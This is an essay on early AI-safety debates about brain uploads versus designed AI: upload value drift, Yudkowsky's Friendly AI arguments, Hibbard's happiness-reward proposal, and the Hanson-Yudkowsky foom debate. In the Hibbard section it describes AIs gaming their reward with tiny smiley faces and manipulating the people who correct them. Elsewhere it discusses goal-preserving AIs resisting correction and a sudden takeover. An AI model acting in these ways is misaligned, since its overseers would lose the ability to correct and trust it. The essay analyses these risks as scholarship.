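Even if uploads' values changed a great deal, they might still have good reasons to leave biological people alone. In 1994 Hanson answered the fear of an upload uprising by comparing it to short people revolting and killing all the tall people. He argued that most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members coordinated, but such revolts are rare. Short people know that another group, such as blond people, might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson concluded that uploads should live and work among ordinary people, and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. In a footnote he extended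 the argument to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt".

Like Hanson's later argument about AIs and the law, this reply doesn't require uploads to keep human values. But minds that run at very different speeds would find it hard to integrate. In his 2012 talk, Hanson expected uploads to socialise mainly with others of similar speed, and the fastest to crowd together in city centres because even signals at the speed of light would seem slow to them. To an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, an hour's conversation with a biological person would feel like nearly six weeks. Few friendships could survive that, and fast uploads might soon become a separate group of the kind Hanson considered most likely to fight.

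Uploads might also find it easier than short people do to organise a revolt. Someone planning a revolt usually doesn't know who will join and who will tell the police, whereas copies of a single person can predict each other fairly well. However, uploads would probably belong to many competing families of copies, which might not trust each other enough to revolt together.

Computing time is the most important thing an upload can own, because the upload stops running without it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that uploads would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to processor time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves could easily steal it. Uploads would also be worth stealing. Hanson had warned in 1994 that a person who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves in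 hidden places. Fair laws and friendly neighbours would not help these copies, and the pirates could change their values however they liked.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought it would be safer for uploads to arrive early, while computers were still slow, because the effects would be more gradual. If expensive hardware could barely run one upload at human speed, the number of copies could hardly double every month. Hanson had similarly argued that delay would make the change more sudden and give the first few uploads a bigger lead over everyone else. Eckersley and Sandberg also saw a weaker reason to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, which was that there would then be more uploads at the start. They favoured open research and free software if people could keep the computers secure, but thought openness might make things worse if they couldn't. They leaned towards openness,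 although software theft has long been common.

### Making an upload cleverer

An upload that has only been sped up and copied still thinks like a human. To become much more intelligent, it would have to change its own brain. The usual objection on LessWrong was that nobody knows which features of a brain contain a person's values, so nobody could tell whether an alteration had changed them. Uploads could stay roughly as intelligent as people, or they could let their values drift until they were intelligent enough to work out how to stop the drift, by which time their values might no longer be human.

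Random changes to an upload's values would partly cancel out, but the values would still tend to drift further from where they started. Suppose a person's values are a point on a map, and each change moves the point one metre in a random direction. After n steps the typical distance from the start is about √n metres, or 10 metres after a hundred steps and 100 metres after ten thousand. The upload has no wish to go back, because it judges each new position by the values it has now. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it also has no written goal to check each new version of itself against.

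A participant in the same discussion replied that human values have always changed, over lifetimes as well as centuries, and that many people are glad of it. Someone who became cleverer and then cared more about animals might say she had come closer to what she always wanted. A large and varied community of uploads could also correct members who went wrong. The other side answered that a lasting wish to learn and grow gives a person no reason to welcome every change an experiment happens to cause. Both sides accepted that altering uploads could go badly, but they disagreed about how likely that was, and neither had a way to find out. The community would be best able to correct its members if they altered themselves in different ways, because if they all bought the same enhancement, their values might change in the same way and none of them would notice anything wrong.

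Uploads have a safeguard that enhanced biological people lack. The unaltered original can stay in storage, then wake up to question the altered copy and refuse to let it continue. This should catch obvious damage, but it would work less well after several rounds of modification, when the original would be judging someone far cleverer who could perhaps talk it into anything.

Another LessWrong contributor considered how an upload could raise its intelligence without understanding the brain. It would make many randomly altered copies of itself, keep those that did best on tests, and repeat the process. Most random alterations do harm, so this would create many mentally damaged people. Anyone willing to do that to copies of themselves is probably not very cautious, and so is a poor choice for the experiment. The contributor suggested long pauses between rounds, so that the improved uploads could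 look for ways to limit the drift in values, or stopping after a modest gain. Either plan would fail if a single rival with the technology carried on. The contributor still thought uploads were probably safer than designed AI, and expected such an experiment to end quite often in something between the best outcome and extinction, because the values might be only partly corrupted.

### How long would the values have to last?

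Human values are unlikely to last for ever if nothing restores them when they change. Suppose a value has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century that an upload experiences. Its chance of surviving is then about two in three over 4,000 years and practically zero over a million.

Salamon's imagined project, with its four-year lead, would gain 4,000 years for work on AI safety. That is a very long time for one mind to stay sane. Nobody has lived much past 120, and Hanson thought that uploads might go crazy or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years. But no single upload would have to work for the whole period, because the project could start a fresh copy from the original scan every forty years and give it its predecessors' notes. Each copy would then need to stay decent only about as long as a good colleague does now. Reading the notes would take up part of each career,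 and the uploads would have to do without large improvements to their own intelligence.

Selection leaves much less time, because it depends on how quickly people can make copies. In the illustration with 1,000 uploads, the low-wage line made up half the population after ten months, well within the four-year lead. The project would therefore have to keep its uploads out of the labour market, decide for itself who gets copied, and prevent theft. If several competitors had uploads, or if one copy leaked, the careful choice of the first volunteers might matter very little within a year or two.

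In an open market like that of *The Age of Em*, biological people would have to rely mainly on the uploads' laws to protect their lives and savings. The fastest uploads would experience thousands of years and might come to care about very different things, but those laws would need to hold for only one or two calendar years. Hanson expected the age to end then, possibly with the invention of a more capable kind of AI, and he did not try to forecast what would follow.

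## Was an unfriendly AI thought easier to build than a friendly one?

Much of the hope for uploads came from fear of designed AI, and much of that fear came from a belief that an Unfriendly AI would be easier to build than a Friendly one. Building a Friendly AI can't be easier than building an AI of any kind, because Friendliness is an extra condition. The early writers disagreed about how much work that condition would add. A careful team could do a few per cent more work and still win a race, but it would probably lose if Friendliness took decades of separate research. Yudkowsky gave the best-known answer, and he became much more pessimistic between 2001 and 2008.

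### The 2001 estimate

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that Friendliness might take great depth of understanding, even compared with what it takes to build an AI at all. But he expected that someone with that understanding would have fairly little work left to do. He predicted that even a project rushing towards the Singularity would spend fewer programmer-hours on Friendliness than on the rest of the AI "by at least an order of magnitude".

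If the rest of the AI takes a million hours, making it Friendly adds no more than 100,000. A rival with the same skill and staff that skipped this work would finish at most about 9 per cent sooner. Yudkowsky thought such a lead would probably be insignificant compared with differences in funding or the researchers' intelligence.

He also wanted a Friendly AI to slow down occasionally so that its programmers could check it. In his example, the AI counts its own improvements. After 50,000 without a check, it stops pursuing further growth and calls the programmers, and at 51,000 it suspends itself until they arrive. These pauses also take time, so he wanted them to be short compared with the usual gap between competing projects.

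The estimate was only a prediction from Yudkowsky's own theory of Friendliness, which he called "confessedly incomplete" in 2003. In a June 2006 email, he accepted that *Creating Friendly AI* was "a legitimate example of what not to do".

### More computing power, less skill

A second argument in the 2001 book lasted longer. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence researchers would need to create an AI as a falling line, whereas people usually pictured a rising curve of computing power that would one day cross the level of the human brain. In 2001 the line was far above human ability. Below it was a row of peaks, one for each of the best AI projects, and AI would arrive when the line fell far enough to touch the tallest peak.

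More computing power makes AI easier to build because it can replace insight. Researchers with enormous computers can try many designs and keep whatever works without knowing why. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason for Friendliness to become easier in the same way, because he thought it depended on architecture and understanding.

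On an invented scale, making an AI Friendly might take a skill of 60, while building an AI might take 100 this year and 5 points less each year after that. At first, anyone who can build an AI has more than enough skill to make it Friendly. After eight years, the two tasks are equally hard. After twelve, building an AI takes a skill of only 40, so teams with a skill between 40 and 60 can build one but can't make it Friendly. The gap keeps widening after that.

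If the model is right, waiting doesn't help. Yudkowsky concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI would be shortly after AI first became feasible, when only the ablest researchers could build one. He thought anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, a common home-computer chip of the time, must be vastly smarter than he was, and he hoped they would also know far more about Friendliness. But he treated being smart enough to accept that Friendliness is necessary as a separate requirement. A brilliant team might believe, as he had until recently, that a superintelligence would be good without any help.

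The weakest part of the model is the constant 60, because more computing power also lets researchers test a design in more situations and train it on more examples of what people want. If that helps, Friendliness gets easier too, and the outcome depends on which task gets easier faster. Yudkowsky had no measurements to settle this. In 2001 he said only that Friendliness did "not obviously" become easier with more computing power, but by 2004 he was writing that computing power "helps not at all".

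### Ten projects or a hundred

Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if computing power were "supersaturated", for example if one machine had a thousand times the power of a human brain. Directed evolution of programs, which de Garis proposed, might then work as well as careful design or better. Yudkowsky thought Friendliness was harder to achieve by evolution than by design, though not much harder. But evolution would do most of the other work very quickly, so programmers would spend most of their time on Friendliness, and a project that skipped it would finish ahead of the rest. He wrote that humanity might then survive if there were ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

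He gave no figures for this, but a simple calculation shows why the number of projects matters so much. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of skipping safety (an invented figure), the chance that none of them did would be about 60 per cent for ten projects (0.95^10) and about 0.6 per cent for a hundred (0.95^100). For a hundred projects to have the same 60 per cent chance as ten, each could have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of skipping safety.

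Real projects would not be independent. If they all read the same convincing paper on safety, or all believed the same mistake, a hundred projects might be about as safe as ten. The calculation also assumes that a single careless project would be fatal, which was the point Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed on most.

### A darker answer

The computing-power argument soon became central to Yudkowsky's case. In a May 2003 mailing-list exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, he said that people who didn't understand what they were doing might still "brute-force" an AI with enough computing power, but that nobody could brute-force Friendliness. He thought few people wanted to destroy the world, but worried that someone would do it by accident.

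A year later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compared building a Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". He listed several ways to solve the easier problem:

- find a few methods that happen to work, and tack them together until the AI can improve itself;
- use a method such as directed evolution, which doesn't keep the AI's goal fixed as it improves;
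- keep the goal perfectly fixed, but without understanding what the goal really is;
- make up for a lack of understanding with sheer computing power.

The builders of a Friendly AI would have to avoid all of these. Yudkowsky thought any particular "meddling dabbler" was unlikely to produce a working AI, but there were many of them, and faster computers kept making the task easier.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected careful builders to do at most a tenth more work than careless ones. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), gave a stronger reason to doubt that estimate. He thought neural networks and evolutionary programming, which were among the most powerful AI techniques of the day, were basically unsuited to Friendly AI. Users of a neural network have no idea how it reaches its decisions. An evolved program usually does what its makers asked in the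 situations they tested, but may do something else as well. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was that researchers would end up with a set of mature, publicly available techniques that could be combined only into an Unfriendly AI, and anyone who wanted a Friendly one would have to redo three decades of work.

He was not certain of this. He wrote that faster computers made it "easier" to succeed at AI while failing at Friendliness, "but thankfully not easy". He also rejected the idea that Friendly AI was impossible. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but no one would get around to solving it in time.

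Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed about the timing but not about what to do. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he predicted that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on finishing the safety work first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building a powerful AI sooner unless you knew that your plan led to a good outcome. That is a good reason for Legg not to hurry, but other teams could still build one first.

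Yudkowsky's later statements are even more pessimistic. In 2023 he called for a total halt to the development of advanced AI. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists a 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Three claims support this pessimism: few goals are good for people, good goals are hard to specify, and goals are hard to preserve while an AI rewrites itself. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

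### Are good goals rare?

In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be less similar to each other "than you are to a petunia". If only a few of the many possible minds care about people, a new AI may seem unlikely to care about them.

But his own examples show that a rare design can still be built reliably. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms of a Toyota Corolla would make a working car, he wrote, yet Toyota makes working cars all the time because its engineers know what they want to build and how to build it. Similarly, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers build chips that multiply reliably by choosing designs they understand. He therefore urged people to stop looking for reasons why AIs in general would be friendly, and to work on choosing one particular AI whose good effects they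 could justifiably predict.

This supports the usual objection to the rarity claim, that engineers don't pick minds at random. They start from designs that already work, want something customers will pay for, and throw away versions that hurt people. Even if only one goal in a trillion were good, a team that knew what it was doing might still hit a good one nine times out of ten, because the rarity of good goals would affect the success rate only of a team that was choosing blindly.

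Yudkowsky could accept all of this and answer that most teams would know less about what they were choosing than they thought. Engineers can reject an AI only for faults they can see. If its goal matches the right one in every test but differs elsewhere, they will keep it. So whether the rarity of friendly AIs is a danger depends on how well people can specify a goal and check it.

The division of AIs into Friendly and Unfriendly also makes the claim that Unfriendly AI is easier to build sound more alarming than necessary. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, recorded a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, compared the Singularity Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later became the head of the AI company Anthropic, answered that he understood the argument for being conservative about dangerous possibilities, but was concerned about whether the whole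 framework of bomb-defusing, "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" was "completely off". Yudkowsky's definition of Unfriendly covers both an AI that sometimes gives harmful advice and one that kills everybody. An AI that is Unfriendly in this broad sense is surely easier to build than a Friendly one, but we can infer little from that about how likely a catastrophe is. One must also argue that small faults become large ones as an AI gains power.

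### Are good goals hard to specify?

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished two ways a well-meaning team could fail. In a philosophical failure, the team gives the AI the goal it intended, but that goal is bad. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't have the goal the team thinks it has.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an idealist who programs an AI to bring about communism. The early communists predicted that workers would have shorter hours and more money, and an AI could discover that this was false. But if the AI's goal is communism itself, and not making people better off, it has no reason to change course when it finds this out. Yudkowsky advised programming ends instead of means.

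A short list of ends would fail too. Say that human values have 245 parts, and that a programmer's Ten Commandments capture ten of them perfectly. The AI will give up any amount of the other 235 for a small gain on the ten. It might keep everyone safe from harm by taking away their liberty. (The 245 comes from Yudkowsky's own illustration and isn't a count.)

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, a helper who knows the diamond is in box B wouldn't do him much good by handing him box A. The AI would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to impose it.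 If the wishes were too muddled to work out, it would call a programmer or shut itself down. The programmers would not have to get every detail right, because the AI could work out which procedure humanity would prefer and switch to it, but their starting procedure would have to work well enough to do this.

Yudkowsky thought "the hard part" was designing a framework that didn't automatically wipe out humanity, whatever nice goal the programmers had in mind. He considered deciding what an AI should want less difficult. In 2003 he had told Hibbard that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity.

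On this view, an Unfriendly AI is easy to build only if its builders don't mind which goal it has. Making an AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal, even making paperclips, would take many of the same skills as making a Friendly one. A dictator who tried to build an obedient AI would probably fail and die along with everyone else, because the AI would not have the goal he thought he had given it. Yudkowsky therefore saw little point in fighting over whose values an AI should have, and compared it to fighting over who gets to commit suicide.

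### Are goals hard to preserve?

An AI that starts with the right goal will still rewrite its own program many times. People often told Yudkowsky that this made Friendly AI impossible, because a clever enough AI could remove any constraint. He answered that being able to do something is not a reason to do it. For example, he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

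The AI might still change its goal by mistake, and Yudkowsky proposed to prevent this with mathematical proof. Engineers who design a chip with 155 million transistors can't correct it after it ships, so they prove beforehand that the design works. A person chooses the main steps of the proof, one program fills in the details and another checks them. A machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, whereas a person who made one error per million steps would make ten thousand errors in checking it. Yudkowsky thought an AI might combine human inventiveness with a machine's accuracy, and prove before each change to itself that its goal would survive.

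In 2004 he called this problem "relatively straightforward" in theory and ranked it the easiest of the three he listed, which was too optimistic. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on an obstacle that comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, a consistent proof system can't prove that it is reliable, so an AI that trusts only what it can prove has trouble approving a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

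Proof also works only for things that can be stated exactly, and nobody has an exact definition of benefiting people as they do of multiplication. An AI could prove that its goal had survived a thousand changes even if the goal had been wrong from the start. Keeping the goal fixed would then make things worse, because the AI would resist correction. Yudkowsky recalled seeing this problem as soon as he asked what would happen if the programmers got the goal wrong on the first try. A Friendly AI must therefore keep its goals through every change it makes to itself while still letting people correct them.

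The builders of an Unfriendly AI can ignore all this, since an AI that drifts from one bad goal to another is still Unfriendly. But the AI itself, like Omohundro's chess robot, would want to protect its current goal, so it should be cautious until it knows how to redesign itself safely. An AI hastily built by amateurs might therefore improve itself more slowly than Yudkowsky feared, unless it was too careless to notice the danger.

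### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Hibbard thought machines could learn good values. In a 2001 article he proposed giving them emotions instead of laws, with "unconditional love for all humans" as the main emotion. Researchers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as a fixed source of reinforcement, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and choose their actions accordingly.

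Yudkowsky used this proposal in his chapter as his main example of a technical failure. He compared it to a famous story, which he warned might not be true, about a neural network meant to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

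A network trained on smiling people might similarly have learned something that usually, but not always, accompanies human happiness. While the AI is weak, it can get its reward only by making real people smile, but once it is powerful, it might get far more by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

In a June 2006 email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard complained that he had never suggested using networks like the Army's, and that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, a machine would recognise human expressions better than people do. He wrote more sharply in an online response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

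Yudkowsky answered that there was no contradiction. The AI might know that the tiny faces weren't people, but its goals depend on the part of it that gives the reward. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code", meaning that it isn't given the code to check and hand back if it is wrong. The programmers could correct the fault only by showing the AI tiny faces labelled "not a smile", and they would have no reason to do that until the AI could make such faces, when it would be too late.

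Yudkowsky was right that knowing what people mean is different from caring about it, and Hibbard was right that the smiley face is a poor example, since a good recogniser would not make such a crude mistake. But a good recogniser can still be dangerous if a powerful machine exploits its mistakes. A recogniser that misjudges only one scene in 10,000 would be excellent in ordinary use. But a machine that searches a hundred million possible scenes for the one with the highest reward would find about 10,000 misjudged ones, and at least one of those may score higher than any scene of a happy person.

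Hibbard also pointed out that he had changed his proposal in 2004. In the new version, the machine never stops learning what happiness looks like. One set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded when the first set classifies people as happy. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. That seems unfair, because people could now correct a mistake after the machine had left the laboratory. But the machine would also have a reason to influence the people who correct it. Yudkowsky had warned in the chapter that an AI designed to satisfy its programmers might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied. It might be easier for a machine like Hibbard's to change what people agree with, or whom it counts as a person, than to make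 everybody happy.

Hibbard thought politics was the bigger problem. In 2003 he predicted that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs and build their own values into them, which would be profit for companies and power for governments. He wanted a public movement to push governments to regulate and inspect AI. If he was right, dangerous AIs would be common because powerful people wanted them, even if safe ones were just as easy to build. Yudkowsky replied that officials couldn't tell from an AI's design whether it was safe, and that even he couldn't write guidelines that would protect a researcher who didn't already understand the problem.

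### Would one project's values decide the outcome?

Whether an unfriendly AI is easier to build matters most if a single failure is enough to ruin everything. Yudkowsky thought it probably was, because an AI might go from modest ability to enormous power before anyone else could catch up. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. In the first self-sustaining run that number was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, or about every 1,200 generations. At 0.9994 it would have halved in the same time. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, but the reaction went from dying away to growing once the number passed 1. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's progress could take off just as suddenly if each improvement led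 on average to slightly more than one further improvement.

Hanson disagreed, and the two argued about it in late 2008 on the blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means a sudden jump in an AI's ability. Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor who hears from UberTool, a company with a set of tools that are good at improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself and expects to be able to take over the world within a few years. Hanson thought the investor should be very sceptical. Firms have always used tools to make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. The few that changed the growth of the whole economy, such as farming and industry, spread to many people and didn't leave their inventors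 in charge.

Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a real case. Engelbart's team invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and used its own inventions to work on the next ones, but it didn't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the tools sped up only a small part of the work, and people still did the thinking with the same brains as before. He argued that an AI that improved its own intelligence would be improving the part that does the inventing.

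They also disagreed about how much an AI would need to learn from others. Hanson thought intelligence depended on a huge stock of knowledge and skills, which many organisations would build up and trade. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the same debate, Yudkowsky wrote that a well-designed mind could do more than a human with less data and computing. It would need only a few programmers as teachers at first and a large supply of electronic data later, so one team could provide everything its AI needed.

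The nuclear comparison shows that steady work can lead to a sudden jump, but AI research may not behave like uranium, because improvements may get harder to find. Hanson's history is evidence about inventions, but all of it comes from a world in which human brains did the inventing. In *New report*, a 2013 post about his paper on the subject, Yudkowsky still listed it as a question for analysis whether a jump would happen in one project or across the whole economy.

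If one careless project can take over the world, the imaginary hundred projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of skipping safety, have a 99.4 per cent chance of causing disaster. If disaster requires more than half of them to be careless, the chance is far below one in a trillion, provided they choose independently. In Hanson's world their choices might not be independent, because a hundred companies that trade and compete would all be under the same pressure to save money on safety. If Friendliness cost much more than the tenth that Yudkowsky allowed for in 2001, most of them might skip it together.

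## Which was expected to arrive first, and would work on uploads hasten unsafe AI?

An upload could become the first superintelligence only if it arrived before a powerful designed AI. Designed AI came first, and by the end of 2026 nobody had uploaded a person, a mouse or even a fly. In the 1990s and 2000s, though, either order seemed possible, and people who hoped for uploads had to decide whether to work on them. Some came to think this work would backfire, because research on copying brains could also help somebody build an AI that had a brain's abilities but didn't share any person's values.

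### The case for uploads first

In 1994, Hanson argued that if designing intelligence is one of the hardest tasks people face, computers will match the brain's raw power well before anyone knows how to program them to think like a person. Uploading could succeed in the meantime, because copying a brain requires good models of its small units but no theory of intelligence. Hanson suspected that hardware was already ahead. In a footnote, he guessed that the computers of 1994 might be powerful enough to run a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, if somebody could write the software. He advised readers to save more and diversify their investments before uploads pushed down wages, and to do the same in case AI came first.

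Fourteen years later, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, based on a two-day workshop in Oxford that Hanson attended. They agreed with Hanson that uploading would not require a theory of intelligence, and added that it had a better-defined goal than AI, where nobody had a clear measure of how far away success was. Having a clearer goal makes uploading easier to forecast but doesn't bring it closer, and AI could succeed sooner than anyone expects because its progress is hard to measure.

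Under the roadmap, technicians would have to preserve a brain, slice it and image every slice. Software would then trace each cell, identify its synapses (the junctions between neurons) and simulate the result along with a body and some surroundings. Jata's *Singularity Summit* (2009), an audience member's notes on a later talk by Sandberg, gives a minimum scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it contains roughly 10^21 blocks of that size. At one byte per block, the raw images would fill a billion one-terabyte drives.

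The computing power needed depended on how much of the brain's detail an upload had to reproduce, which nobody knew. The roadmap's estimates were about 10^18 operations per second for a fairly simple model of firing neurons, 10^22 for one that follows the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell, and 10^25 for one that adds the cell's chemistry. On the trends of the time, a million dollars would buy these amounts in 2019, 2033 and 2044 respectively, at the earliest. These dates were for the hardware alone, so uploads would arrive later if scanning or neuroscience took longer. Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft and stressed how speculative much of it was.

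### The case for AI first

The usual reply was that a computer able to run an upload would also be an excellent tool for AI research. Instead of running one upload at human speed for a year, its owner could test 8,760 AI designs for an hour each. This is Yudkowsky's point that computing power can replace insight, and it challenges Hanson's expectation that powerful hardware would be available before anyone could write the software for it.

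One critic on LessWrong compared uploading to scanning birds, which few people bothered with once planes could fly. Others answered that intelligence, unlike flight, may not depend on a few simple principles. If it is instead a large collection of separate tricks, copying a brain that already has them could be the easiest way to get them all.

Another contributor imagined how uploads might arrive first. A team emulates a small mammal's brain, which weighs about a gram, at a thousandth of its natural speed. Emulating a human brain at full speed would take about a million times as much computing power. If that had to come from better chips, it would take 20 doublings, or roughly two to three decades, and AI researchers could use that time to apply what they had learned from the small brain. But the demonstration might persuade an army to spend billions, and programmers might find ways to make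 the emulation far more efficient. Human uploads could then follow within a few years.

Most of this debate was about copying a brain versus designing a mind piece by piece, with less attention to training. Training a large network by trial and error takes a lot of hardware, which Hanson expected to arrive early, but much less of the understanding that he expected to arrive late.

### Spillover into neuromorphic AI

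An AI company might benefit from uploading research even if only one of the steps needed to upload a person succeeds. Suppose neuroscientists discover the rule by which connections in the human cortex strengthen and weaken as a person learns, but can't yet measure the strength of those connections in a preserved brain. They couldn't upload anyone, but a company could build a large artificial network that learns by the same rule and train it for any purpose. This neuromorphic AI might learn as well as a person does without having any person's affections or conscience.

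Bostrom made a similar prediction in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that work on emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude and distorted copy of a human mind. He compared taking ideas from the brain to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred a mathematical approach to AI because programmers who had to work everything out themselves would be more likely to understand what they were building.

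Daniel Eth, an applied physicist at Yale who compared the routes to AI in 2017, noted that Bostrom considered the neuromorphic route the least safe. A neuromorphic AI would be messier than one built from the ground up, so it would be harder to give it the values its makers chose. Eth suggested developing tiny probes that can record activity inside brain cells. He thought the probes should help uploads more than neuromorphic AI, because an upload would need that much detail and a neuromorphic AI might not.

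It is hard to find other research that helps only uploads. Salamon and Shulman listed three main inputs to uploading: hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which researchers use to interpret the images. They thought extra money would make little difference to hardware but could help automate imaging and speed up computational neuroscience, which they considered the most likely bottleneck. But progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. Salamon said she was least sure about the part of the argument concerning whether anyone could make uploads come first.

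People who wanted uploads were aware of the overlap. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists it as a benefit, since partial results could be useful in pattern recognition and AI. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who also attended the Oxford workshop, later warned that the research might reveal the crucial insights somebody needed to build a superintelligent AI. He gave this warning at a meeting described in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*.

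*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a more recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It concludes that solving almost all the problems of uploading would be great for humanity, but solving 5 to 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, because AI companies would use the results. A research programme that makes any progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

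The essay also criticises using machine learning as a short cut when a team can't measure how some part of the brain works. The team could train the missing part until the whole emulation performs well. The result might behave like the original person for thirty seconds and then gradually become something else, because the trained part would learn in a way that no human does. A part that works is easier to find than the part a human has, so each gap filled this way could add ability without adding human values.

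People disagreed about how much work on uploads would hasten unsafe AI. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter doubted that neuromorphic AI would come before uploads. They argued that knowing how a neuron works doesn't tell you how to assemble billions of them into a mind, just as knowing how a transistor works doesn't tell you how to write an AI. Someone replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, and that the brain provides a working example, parts of which are fairly simple. The Effective Altruism Forum essay allows that mapping the brain's wiring might do more good than harm if researchers don't try to work out the brain's learning rules, though its author believes this only "a little bit".

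*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring general AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. That seems a good reason not to worry much about such a project today. The estimate is less relevant to 2011, when nobody knew how much AI would need to borrow from the brain. It is also for a modest sum, and a project large enough to have a real chance of uploading someone might reveal much more.

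### Advice from a workshop in 2011

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on these questions after its 2011 Singularity Summit, and Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report. The participants thought neuromorphic AI was likely to come before uploads. They gave humanity roughly a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if designed AI came first, whether or not its builders tried to make it Friendly.

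*What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes a workshop report's "current collective best guess" that people should not speed up the technology behind uploads. The deciding reason was that a push for uploads would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner, which the participants thought would leave less chance of a good outcome. According to the report, the workshop's way of collecting opinions had "many shortcomings".

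One participant in the discussion asked whether the same reasoning also counted against speeding up designed AI, and was told that it did. The questioner had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, because it seemed to help builders of Unfriendly AI as much as builders of Friendly AI. They guessed that emulation research might offer more safe topics, but said they knew less about it.

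Two years earlier, most people at a similar workshop had hoped for uploads. The advice doesn't necessarily contradict that hope, because someone can be glad if uploads arrive first and still think that working towards them would probably produce something else.

### Two dangerous transitions

Uploads would not remove the need to make designed AI safe. As Salamon and Shulman had pointed out, uploads would eventually build designed AI unless they stopped AI research for good. People would then have to survive both the arrival of uploads and the later arrival of AI. Having uploads first would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from the later AI by more than the risk that uploads added.

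*Superintelligence 27*, a guide for the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists his reasons for thinking that uploads might make the arrival of advanced AI safer. A new AI would find it harder to race ahead of a world that already contained many fast uploads. A mind is probably easier to control when it is not too different from those of its controllers, and uploads would be closer to the AI in speed, and perhaps in intelligence, than biological people. Like Salamon and Shulman, Bostrom also thought the leading team could use its uploads to gain time.

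Bostrom had doubts about each supposed advantage of uploads. He shared the familiar worries about modified uploads and inaccurate copies. He also thought the change to a world of uploads might be slower than an intelligence explosion, which would give people time to react but could also leave several rival powers racing to build AI. He concluded that uploads would probably reduce the danger of the first transition, but that their effect on the total danger was unclear. The case for promoting them was stronger for someone who doubted that biological people could ever solve the problem of controlling AI.

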